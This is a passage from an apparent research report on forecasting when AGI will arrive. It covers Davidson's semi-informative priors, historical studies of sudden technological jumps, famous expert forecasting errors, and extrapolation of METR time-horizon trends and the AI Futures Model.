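| 1/100 | 50% | 1/170 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 1/370 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1/1070 | 1.5% | about 1% |

The lower the first-trial probability, the less the years without success change the estimate. Someone who expected AGI to take about three centuries learns little from seventy years without it.

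The other choices matter less. Suppose *f* is 1/100 and a century of effort fails. The annual chance falls to 1/1100 with 0.1 virtual successes, to 1/200 with one, and to 1/110 with ten. Davidson thinks 0.1 lowers the chance too much after a century of failure and ten barely lowers it, so he uses between 0.5 and 1. Within that range, the choice only lowers the 4.2% in the table to 3.6%.

Starting the count in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain has, raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting it in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers the estimate to 0.2% if every ancient year counts as much as a modern one. But technology advanced very slowly in ancient times. If each year counts in proportion to population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before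 1956 count as only about 140 to 220 modern years, and the estimate is about 3%.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

The result therefore depends mainly on *f*, which data about AGI cannot settle. Davidson estimates *f* from four reference classes, which are sets of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

He thinks the most relevant class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists eleven, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list contains only successes, and including failures would lower the rate. His optimistic estimate is 1/50, which gives AGI an even chance of arriving in the first fifty years. His conservative estimate is 1/300, which gives it a 25% chance in the first hundred. He thinks anything below 1/3000 is hard to justify, given how often science has reached its big goals.

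The next class helps check whether the first-trial probability, *f*, is too high. By his count, scientists in 2020 were trying to build about ten technologies that could transform society. A high *f* for all ten would imply that such transformations happen often. If we expect fewer than 0.5 of the ten to arrive in a decade, *f* should be below 1/100, and if we expect fewer than 0.25, it should be below 1/300. He gives these exact numbers very little weight.

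He also considers past developments that transformed work and society. He assumes that there have been two, and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives an upper limit of 1/130 for AGI, because AGI in particular must be less likely than *some* development of that size. But two cases are very few, and he accepts that there may be no truly comparable ones.

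The best data are on mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures took to resolve and found that an open one had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Davidson still ranks this class as the least informative, because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

He combined the four by judgement and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. This matches the conservative reading of the technology projects, so that class strongly influences his estimate. He calls all four arguments fairly weak, and says people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. He picked these classes because he could get usable numbers from them. His reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold,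 which would presumably give a lower estimate.

Summaries of the method can confuse the first-trial probability with the final estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives 4% as the best-guess first-trial probability, but 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would be 1/25, twice the highest value Davidson considers defensible.

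### Counting researchers or computing power

If a trial is a calendar year, a year with a hundred researchers counts as much as a year with a hundred thousand. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the field's cumulative researcher-years. He uses percentages because his uncertainty about AGI's difficulty spans several orders of magnitude. On this definition, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 adds as many trials as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

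A field that grows at a steady rate gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more. He assumes that a chance of 1/300 a year suits a field growing at 4.3% annually, the average for US research from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11%, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers. AI then gets about two and a half times the usual number of trials, so the 64 years to 2020 count as roughly 160 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 as roughly 40 (calculated here). The extra past failures lower the chance per trial, but the extra future trials outweigh this, and the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If 8.6% counts as normal growth instead of 4.3%, the probability rises only to 5%.

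He also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the most compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. To convert compute into research, he uses an OpenAI analysis of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while the field's accumulated researcher-years roughly doubled. He therefore treats five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of research. If compute becomes a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and the largest training run then costs between $100 million and $100 billion, as he assumes, the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 10%.

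The published figure for compute is 15%, because he averages this result with three models based on biology. One, which gives AGI a 50% chance by the time a training run uses as much compute as a human brain does in thirty years, produces 12%. The other two start counting failures only once a training run uses as much compute as a brain does in two weeks. By 2020, AI developers had only recently passed that point, so these models include almost no failures and give about 18% and 22%. The rise from 4% to 15% is therefore due partly to the growth of compute and partly to a later start date.

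| A trial is | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

His assumptions about compute may already be too low. Even his high-spending case, which assumes $100 billion, implies that the largest training run grows only about 2.5-fold a year (calculated here). 80,000 Hours reports threefold annual growth in all AI compute. That is a different quantity, but it suggests that the high-spending case is now the better guide to the next few years.

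### The overall estimate

For the final estimate, Davidson gives a weight of 30% to each of the three definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. After adjusting for the failure to build AGI by 2020, he gets an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

The low estimate for 2036 is 1%, based on a first-trial probability of 1/1000, no allowance for compute and an initial 20% chance that AGI is impossible. The high estimate is 18%, based on a first-trial probability of 1/100, mostly late start dates and more weight on researchers and compute. Spread evenly over the sixteen years, the low, central and high estimates are equivalent to about 0.6%, 5% and 12% per decade (calculated here). He also reports that if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6%, or about 4% per decade.

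Laplace's rule has another problem if AGI might be impossible. Its high estimates for the early years can make a forecaster more pessimistic later. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise used the rule. Under the rule, the chance of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI was only 1 in 65, so after 64 failures this person should be 94% sure that AGI is impossible and give it about a 1% chance by 2036 (calculated here). If they had started with a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead, the chance of impossibility would have risen only to 29%, and they would give AGI a 6.3% chance by 2036.

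Nobody has yet shown that the method forecasts well. Davidson suggested testing it on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, but left that for future work.

### Whether a "first trial" means anything

An obvious objection is that the chance of achieving AGI was not the same in 1957 as in 2020. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on the electric light for centuries with no chance of success, while by Edison's time the materials and theory existed and several people were close. No first attempt at AGI had a definite chance of success, so it is unclear what the first-trial probability describes, even though it largely determines the result.

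Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic, and tests how much it matters by requiring several separate achievements before AGI exists. He keeps the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at about 25%. In these models, the annual chance starts near zero, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, compared with 4.2% in the simple model. If the achievements have to come in order, the annual chance after about fifty years is still within a factor of two of the simple model's. However, these models assume only that at least one achievement remains, so someone who knew that several independent ones remained would get a much lower probability.

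His Appendix 12 makes a more basic reply, which is that the method doesn't need trials at all. With one virtual success, the formula implies that the probability of AGI taking exactly *n* years, as seen from 1956, is about

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta+n)^2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{f}-1$$

where β is also the median wait. A forecaster can simply adopt this curve as a statement of belief. "A first-trial probability of 1/300" then means an even chance of AGI within about three hundred years and a 25% chance within one hundred, and people can argue about that without imagining a trial.

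Davidson expects any other reasonable curve to change the result by less than a factor of two, though he says the argument is not watertight. If the probability never declined from its first-year value of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.3% instead of 4.2%. With a first-year value of 1/100, it would be 16% instead of 8.9%.

This answers the complaint about meaning well, and a factor of two is small compared with the tenfold range he allows for *f*. But he excludes any curve that singles out a particular period as especially likely, because nobody in 1956 could have justified one. Someone in 2026 may have good reasons to single out a period, based on evidence that the method leaves out.

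### Using the estimate in 2026

The formula gives the same probability whether AI has made no progress since 1956 or AGI is a month away. Davidson excluded AI's achievements, expert surveys and estimates of how much compute AGI needs so that readers could add them separately. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI was still far from being able to run a company or do scientific research. By late 2026, with AI already speeding up its own development, the same omission probably makes them too low.

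Other forecasters start from the evidence Davidson left out. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's original model predicted the arrival of the Automated Coder from METR's measurements of AI's time horizon in coding. Davidson says a prior is not worth working out when other evidence is reliable and informative, such as a company's announcement of the release date of its next phone. Trends in AI are much less conclusive than such an announcement, so the prior is still of some use.

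One use of the starting estimate is to test the argument that AGI can't be close because people have failed to build it for seventy years. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, seventy years of failure reduce the annual chance by less than a fifth. Someone who relies on the failures alone and gives AGI a 1% chance in the next decade would have had to expect in 1956 that it would take about a thousand years. If they have other reasons for the 1%, they should argue from those.

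The prior also affects how strong the other evidence has to be. A probability of 4% for the next decade means odds of 1 to 24, so to reach 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 24 times as likely if AGI is coming within the decade as if it isn't. Reaching the 15% per decade implied by the LEAP experts' dates up to 2039 requires evidence that is only about four times as likely. To reach 50%, someone who starts at 12% needs a factor of about 7, and someone who starts at 1% needs a factor of 99 (all calculated here). Two people can therefore agree on what recent progress shows and still give very different probabilities.

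A forecaster who does this has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The 4% is already somewhat higher because of rapid growth in researchers and compute, so the forecaster shouldn't raise it again for that growth. The abilities AI systems have shown are new evidence, because the person in isolation never heard about them.

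## How often past technologies arrived by surprise

People who think AGI could arrive suddenly often point to the atomic bomb or the aeroplane, which both went from doubtful to real within a few years. A technology can be a surprise because its performance jumps far ahead of the earlier trend, which forecasters call a discontinuity, or because it arrives when experts did not expect it.

Sudden jumps in technological progress do not always coincide with surprises to experts. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was more than thirty times as fast as the record-holding aircraft, but anyone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted the jump, according to Grace (2020) in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, reports that experts misjudged penicillin so badly that its development stalled for ten years.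 Yet Grace found no abrupt change in US syphilis deaths when doctors began to use it.

### The search for jumps

Between 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace, who also led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts studied sudden jumps in technological progress. They wanted a baseline for how likely AI is to make such a jump, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). They collected about ninety suggested examples by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching Google for images of abrupt graphs, and offering rewards ($50 to $500 per example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*). They had time to study about twenty areas of technology, in which they measured 37 trends (38 by another of their counts).

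They expressed the size of a jump in years of earlier progress:

$$\text{size} = \frac{\text{progress since the last record}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since the last record}$$

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new device takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. By the same calculation, a field that stalls for a century and then catches up to its old trend all at once has made no jump.

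A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate and a longer one as large. The researchers called a jump robust if they judged by eye that it clearly broke with the earlier trend. They found ten events that caused large, robust jumps and five that caused moderate, robust ones. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to show a clear break.

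| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
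| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Such jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.001 per trend per year, or about 1% per decade, and about 2% per decade for the trends that had at least one (calculated here). Large jumps were rare, but they accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. They also tended to come with a lasting change of pace. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump.

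Grace thinks many details of the data are wrong, but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries. The sizes of the jumps are much less certain than the list. The Great Eastern was 400 years ahead of the trend if ships were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating along a steeper curve, which fits the warships of the time better.

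### New physics, a crossed threshold and sudden investment

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half the strength of TNT, per unit of weight, to about twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. On these rounded figures, strength doubled every 500 years, then eleven times at once (calculated here). The table's figure of 7,000 years comes from the fuller data in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*.

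In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) argues that atomic bombs brought a sudden jump in explosive power mainly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with no energy source in between. Grace sees no obvious equivalent of this energy gap in AI. A more common explanation for the jump is that a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, which made a weak atomic bomb impossible. Grace rejects this as the main cause because physicists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first explosion. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually over those years, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

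The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The money brought the date forward, but it could not have made chemical explosives thousands of times stronger. The first bomb was a usable weapon, although the first version of a technology is usually close to useless. Korzekwa argues that secrecy, haste and very scarce materials forced the engineers to solve the practical problems before they tested anything. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, an online discussion from 2021, argues instead that the bomb worked because physicists could calculate its yield in advance. By contrast, Thomas Savery built a steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of such engines. If the commenter is right, the first AGI may be clumsy, because AI developers rely far more on trial and error than the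 bomb's designers did.

New physics also caused a jump in the working temperature of superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at low temperatures. From 1911 to 1986 the highest working temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 a ceramic reached 35 kelvin, which was only 26 years ahead of the trend but should have been impossible under that theory. A related ceramic reached 93 kelvin the next year. Progress then sped up to 5.7 kelvin a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.

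The fast period was short. The temperature record for superconductivity at normal pressure stood at 133 kelvin from 1993 until 2026, when physicists in Houston reached 151 kelvin (James, 2026, *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record*). The record therefore rose by an average of about 0.55 kelvin a year after 1993, not much faster than before the breakthrough (calculated here).

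Transatlantic flight needed no new physics. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, so it would have been about six years ahead of ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic. Aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then they had been getting faster for sixteen years. The record for crossing speed then rose by all of that progress at once. AI Impacts measured a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, although the speed and range of aeroplanes had both improved step by step.

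AGI could arrive in the same way. If a job needs ten skills and AI is still bad at one of them, years of progress in the other nine may have little effect on employment until the tenth is good enough. Employment would then change suddenly, which a forecaster could anticipate by tracking each skill but not by watching employment alone.

Some of the other jumps happened mainly because someone wanted to build something extremely large. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern for a trade to the Far East that never had enough passengers, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The German army gave up accuracy and explosive power so that the Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away. Grace found that jumps were much more common in features such as size than in measures closer to a technology's purpose. Trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps of any kind, compared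 with 0.7 for other trends.

Sudden investment is unlikely to cause a large jump in AI by this definition, because AI's inputs already grow fast. If computing power triples every year, a project that suddenly uses ten times as much as its rivals is about two years ahead. To be ten years ahead, it would have to use 59,000 times as much (both figures calculated here). The definition also has a weakness, because two years of AI progress could take a system past AGI without counting as even a moderate jump.

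### Sempere's fifty technologies

AI Impacts looked specifically for jumps, so its sample can't show how common they are. In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried a less selective sample of fifty technologies from a list of histories on Wikipedia, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had probably jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't.

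He called twelve of the jumps "big", which is 24% of the list. They were in aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Photography, ceramics, hearing aids and the roller coaster were among the technologies without a jump.

Sempere guessed that a more thorough study would confirm a third of the twelve as large and robust. That leaves four in fifty, which he rounded to 10%. To estimate how long a technology takes to jump, he counted the years from 1750 or from the beginning of the technology, whichever was later. The average wait, excluding printing, was 88 years, so he used a rate of about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all.

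For AI, he raised the chance of ever making a large, robust jump to 30%, and the chance per year, if it does, to 2%. He did so partly because GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had just released, might have been such a jump. He said the adjustment was not principled and that more thought might change the result substantially. The figures in the last column are this report's own calculations.

| | Chance of ever making a large jump | Chance per year if it does | Chance per decade |
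|---|---|---|---|
| A technology that will jump at some point | 100% | 1% | About 10% |
| Any technology | 10% | 1% | About 1% |
| AI, with Sempere's adjustment | 30% | 2% | About 5.5% |

The 88-year average covers only technologies that have already jumped. Including those that have yet to jump would lengthen it, so 1% a year may be too high. Davidson's list has a similar flaw because it includes only completed technologies. The figures in the middle row are also for a technology at its start. If AI has gone seventy years without a large jump, its chance of ever making one falls from 10% to about 5%, and its chance per decade falls to about 0.5% (calculated here).

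Sempere added that the estimates might apply only while people do the research. AI is now speeding up its own development, so a rate drawn from past human inventors is a weaker guide than when he published it.

### What experts expected

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told an audience in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", according to the *Times* report quoted by Today in Science History. The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in London and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first one ran on 2 December 1942, and Adams (2013) notes in *Anniversary* that it worked on the first attempt.

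The historical record complicates the popular story that the world's leading expert was wrong within a day. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, explains that Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from an accelerator, which really is a hopeless way to produce power. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he also understood how much energy the nucleus holds, and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. The date of Szilard's idea is uncertain too, because he told the story in two ways. A historian on the BBC's *A Point of View* finds it more plausible that the idea came in October, after weeks of thought.

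Rutherford was right about the method he knew but could not assess one that nobody had thought of. Forecasters who study today's AI methods may be in the same position, whether they conclude that AGI is far away or close.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that when Isidor Rabi asked his colleague Enrico Fermi in 1939 what he thought of chain reactions, Fermi called them a "remote possibility" and explained that he meant 10%. Rabi objected that 10% isn't remote. Three years later, Fermi led the team that produced the first chain reaction. His 10% may have been a reasonable forecast, but anyone who heard only "remote possibility" would have prepared badly.

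In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Wright was remembering, seven years later, a remark he made when his gliders were disappointing him. Still, his story shows that even the person closest to a technology can misjudge its arrival by decades.

Many forecasts have also been too early. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, within two decades. It took until December 2022 for a laboratory in California to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, and that was a single brief shot, far short of a power station. Moravec's original date for human-level machines, 2010, was also too early.

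People retell the Rutherford story because it is surprising. Richard Rhodes opens his history of the atomic bomb with Szilard waiting at a London traffic light, as the Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out. People rarely retell stories about physicists who correctly doubted a machine that never worked. A collection of famous mistakes can therefore show that a technology may arrive earlier than experts expect, but not how often this happens. Estimating that would require a list of experts' forecasts made before anyone knew the outcome, including the unremarkable ones.

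Korzekwa looked more broadly at the experts behind major inventions and found that they usually disagreed about what would work until it did. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed, and the scientists of the Manhattan Project gave widely varying estimates of the bomb's yield, including zero. He estimates a roughly 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns, including this one, is mostly wrong. If this pattern holds, disagreement among AI experts is not evidence that AGI is far away, nor that it is close, since experts presumably disagree just as much about projects that fail.

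### From past jumps to a forecast of AGI

An AI Impacts researcher commented on Sempere's post that the two studies measure different stages of the same screening process. AI Impacts' 32% is the share of strong suspects that turned out to have a large, robust jump. Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that are strong suspects. The two lists had eight technologies in common. Sempere thought seven of them had plausibly made a big jump, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. At that rate, AI Impacts would confirm about five of Sempere's twelve, or 10% of the fifty (calculated here), which agrees with his own guess.

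But the researcher thought the true rate for a single technology could be much lower. "Robotics" covers hundreds of inventions, and a heading that broad will probably include a big jump somewhere even if jumps are very rare. Sempere replied that 24% of both the broad and the narrow headings on his list had big jumps. That is some evidence against the objection, although a comparison of so few cases could easily miss a real difference.

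The choice of measure is a bigger problem. Nuclear weapons were 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but they may not have been an advance in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it replaced, excluding development costs, while the TNT cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough because the second figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. The choice of measure also matters for the transistor, one of Sempere's twelve. He meant the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible, but his critics replied that it was slower and less reliable than its rivals at first and that the price of computation kept falling at the same rate when it appeared.

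Another commenter thought this made the whole exercise nearly useless, because with enough hindsight somebody can always find a measure that rose smoothly. European ships improved gradually, but that didn't help the Aztecs prepare for their arrival. The commenter would rather ask whether a change came too suddenly for the people it affected to respond. That is a better question for someone deciding how to prepare for AGI, but it can't provide a base rate until somebody counts how often such sudden changes have happened.

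Even a perfect base rate for jumps would not be a base rate for AGI, because AI could make a large jump in one skill and still be far from AGI, or reach AGI through smooth progress. The AI researcher Rohin Shah accepted Sempere's 24% as reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but he put the chance of a huge jump just as AI reaches human level well below 5%. His estimate was lower because that is one particular moment in a long history, many people have worked hard on AI for decades and have probably found the easy improvements, and nobody could name anything that would cause the jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* likewise calls the default chance of any particular jump "quite low".

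Shah was continuing an argument from the 2021 discussion, which Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published as a transcript. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued there that valuable inventions generally take a lot of work, and that more people work on the ones that look more valuable. He said the Wright brothers could get ahead because early aeroplanes were worth so little that hardly anyone else was trying to build them. AI is a large field, so he thought a small team would rarely find an idea that changes everything at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could advance abruptly, answered that research often stops benefiting from extra people after the first fifty or so, and that some inventions have no weaker predecessors that do part of their job.

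Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, doubted that we could learn much about AGI from the histories of steam engines and telescopes. The power of the first atomic bomb depended on physics, and the power of the first AGI will depend on how intelligence works. Shah thought that if abrupt, high-impact inventions are rare in many fields, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody knows it, and we should assume AI follows the pattern until evidence shows otherwise. He would start from a probability of about 5% and raise it if AGI needed something as new as nuclear physics was in 1938. He saw no sign of that, because he expected AGI to be a larger version of existing systems. The base rate is therefore most useful to people who already believe that AGI will come from known methods. Those who think it needs a new idea have more reason to expect a jump but less reason to expect AGI soon.

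The 5.5% per decade is best treated as a small addition to an estimate made in other ways. If we generously assume that any large jump in AI would be enough to produce AGI, and that jumps are independent of the ordinary trend, someone who gives AGI a 40% chance in the next decade without a jump should raise that to 43%, and someone who starts from 4%, as Davidson's method suggests, should raise it to 9% (calculated here). The possibility of a jump can therefore double the estimate of a forecaster who expects a long wait, while barely changing the estimate of one who already expects AGI soon.

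## Extrapolating measured trends in AI

Base rates from past technologies leave out everything that AI systems can do today. Trend extrapolation starts from those abilities. The forecaster chooses a measure of AI's ability, estimates how fast it is growing, decides what level would count as AGI or a step towards it, and works out when the measure will reach that level. If the measure doubles every *D* months, the wait in months is

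$$t = D \times \log_2\frac{\text{level needed}}{\text{present level}}$$

The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all the disagreement is about the inputs.

The biological anchors report, an influential early forecast from 2020, used computing power as its measure. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. She then estimated when somebody could afford a training run that large. Her median was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, now at METR, found her forecasts for software engineering in 2026 much too conservative a month after making them. By November, according to Mother Jones, she thought some evidence "naively implies" extreme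 superintelligence within a year.

### The measures in use

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve relating each model's success rate to the time people took. A model's 50% horizon is the human completion time at which its curve crosses 50%.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
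|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours |

The last figure comes from Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and the others from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Lee adds that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures to estimate an upper limit from. Naam cites Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best models of late 2026, which Todd derived from Anthropic's internal benchmark index. On 20 November METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment,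 Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

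A tenfold increase in task length, however, adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so it can't explain the fast growth since o1.

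Forecasters also use three other measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one scale. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project took the current score to be 161, rising by 15 points a year. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched it, according to Zvi, in *AI #195*. At the August rate, those 13 points would have taken about ten months (calculated here).
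- Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Estimates for early 2026 run from 1.04x, in a METR study, to 4x, in a survey of Anthropic's staff.
- Revenue shows what customers will pay for. The leading AI developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Anthropic's coding product alone was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, as Kokotajlo and colleagues report.

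Naam's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At fifteen points a year, the horizon would double every four months (calculated here), which is METR's recent trend. A forecaster still has to decide whether to extend that pace or the seven-month doubling of the years before 2024. Going from 16 hours to a 2,000-hour working year takes seven doublings, or 28 months at the recent pace and 49 at the older one (calculated here). *METR Time Horizons* (2026) argues that the slower pace will probably return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest.

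### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025, is the most detailed public attempt to turn such trends into dates. It estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive, then when the rest of AI research will be automated, and finally when superintelligence will arrive.

The original version extrapolates METR's time horizon against effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the leading AI, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that a trend over calendar time would miss the coming slowdown in investment and hiring, as well as any speed-up from AI that does AI research.

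The model also allows the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling needing less effective compute than the one before. Lifland gives this about a 90% chance. He reasons that if AI eventually beats the best people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be unlimited, which steady doubling can never achieve. He also thinks an AI that can do a hundred-year task would need few new skills for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one minute to five takes many. He set the strength of the effect largely from such intuitions and gave only some weight to how well the curve fits past data.

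To see how much this matters, consider an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which Claude Mythos Preview had in early 2026. The waits below are this report's own calculations, and they assume that effective compute grows steadily and that the horizon's next doubling takes four months.

| 80% horizon needed | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
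| 125 working years | 5.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Unlimited | Never | 3.3 years |

The horizon becomes unlimited after 3.3 years if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, but after 33 years if each takes only 1% less. It is hard to tell these two rates apart with a few years of noisy measurements.

Forecasters do hold views as far apart as the requirements in the table. In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year, while Lifland thought it would need 125 years. According to Lifland's comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time of 4 months with Lifland's 4.5 moved the model's date from June to October 2028, and then replacing the one-year requirement with 125 years moved it to December 2029. Lifland attributes most of the disagreement about the requirement to different views on how reliable the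 AI has to be and how to count the length of a task that many people do in parallel.

### How the forecasts moved

The table gives each forecaster's median for the Automated Coder, provided that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10% and 90% dates in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | November 2027 | January 2027, April 2030 |
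| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | January 2030 | June 2027, October 2070 |
| Halstead | No forecast | No forecast | January 2029 | January 2027, January 2050 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the April change partly to METR's revised set of tasks, which showed a faster trend, and to newly tested models, which kept up with it. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, which had been 5.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change lowered the target, so faster measured growth only partly explains the new date.

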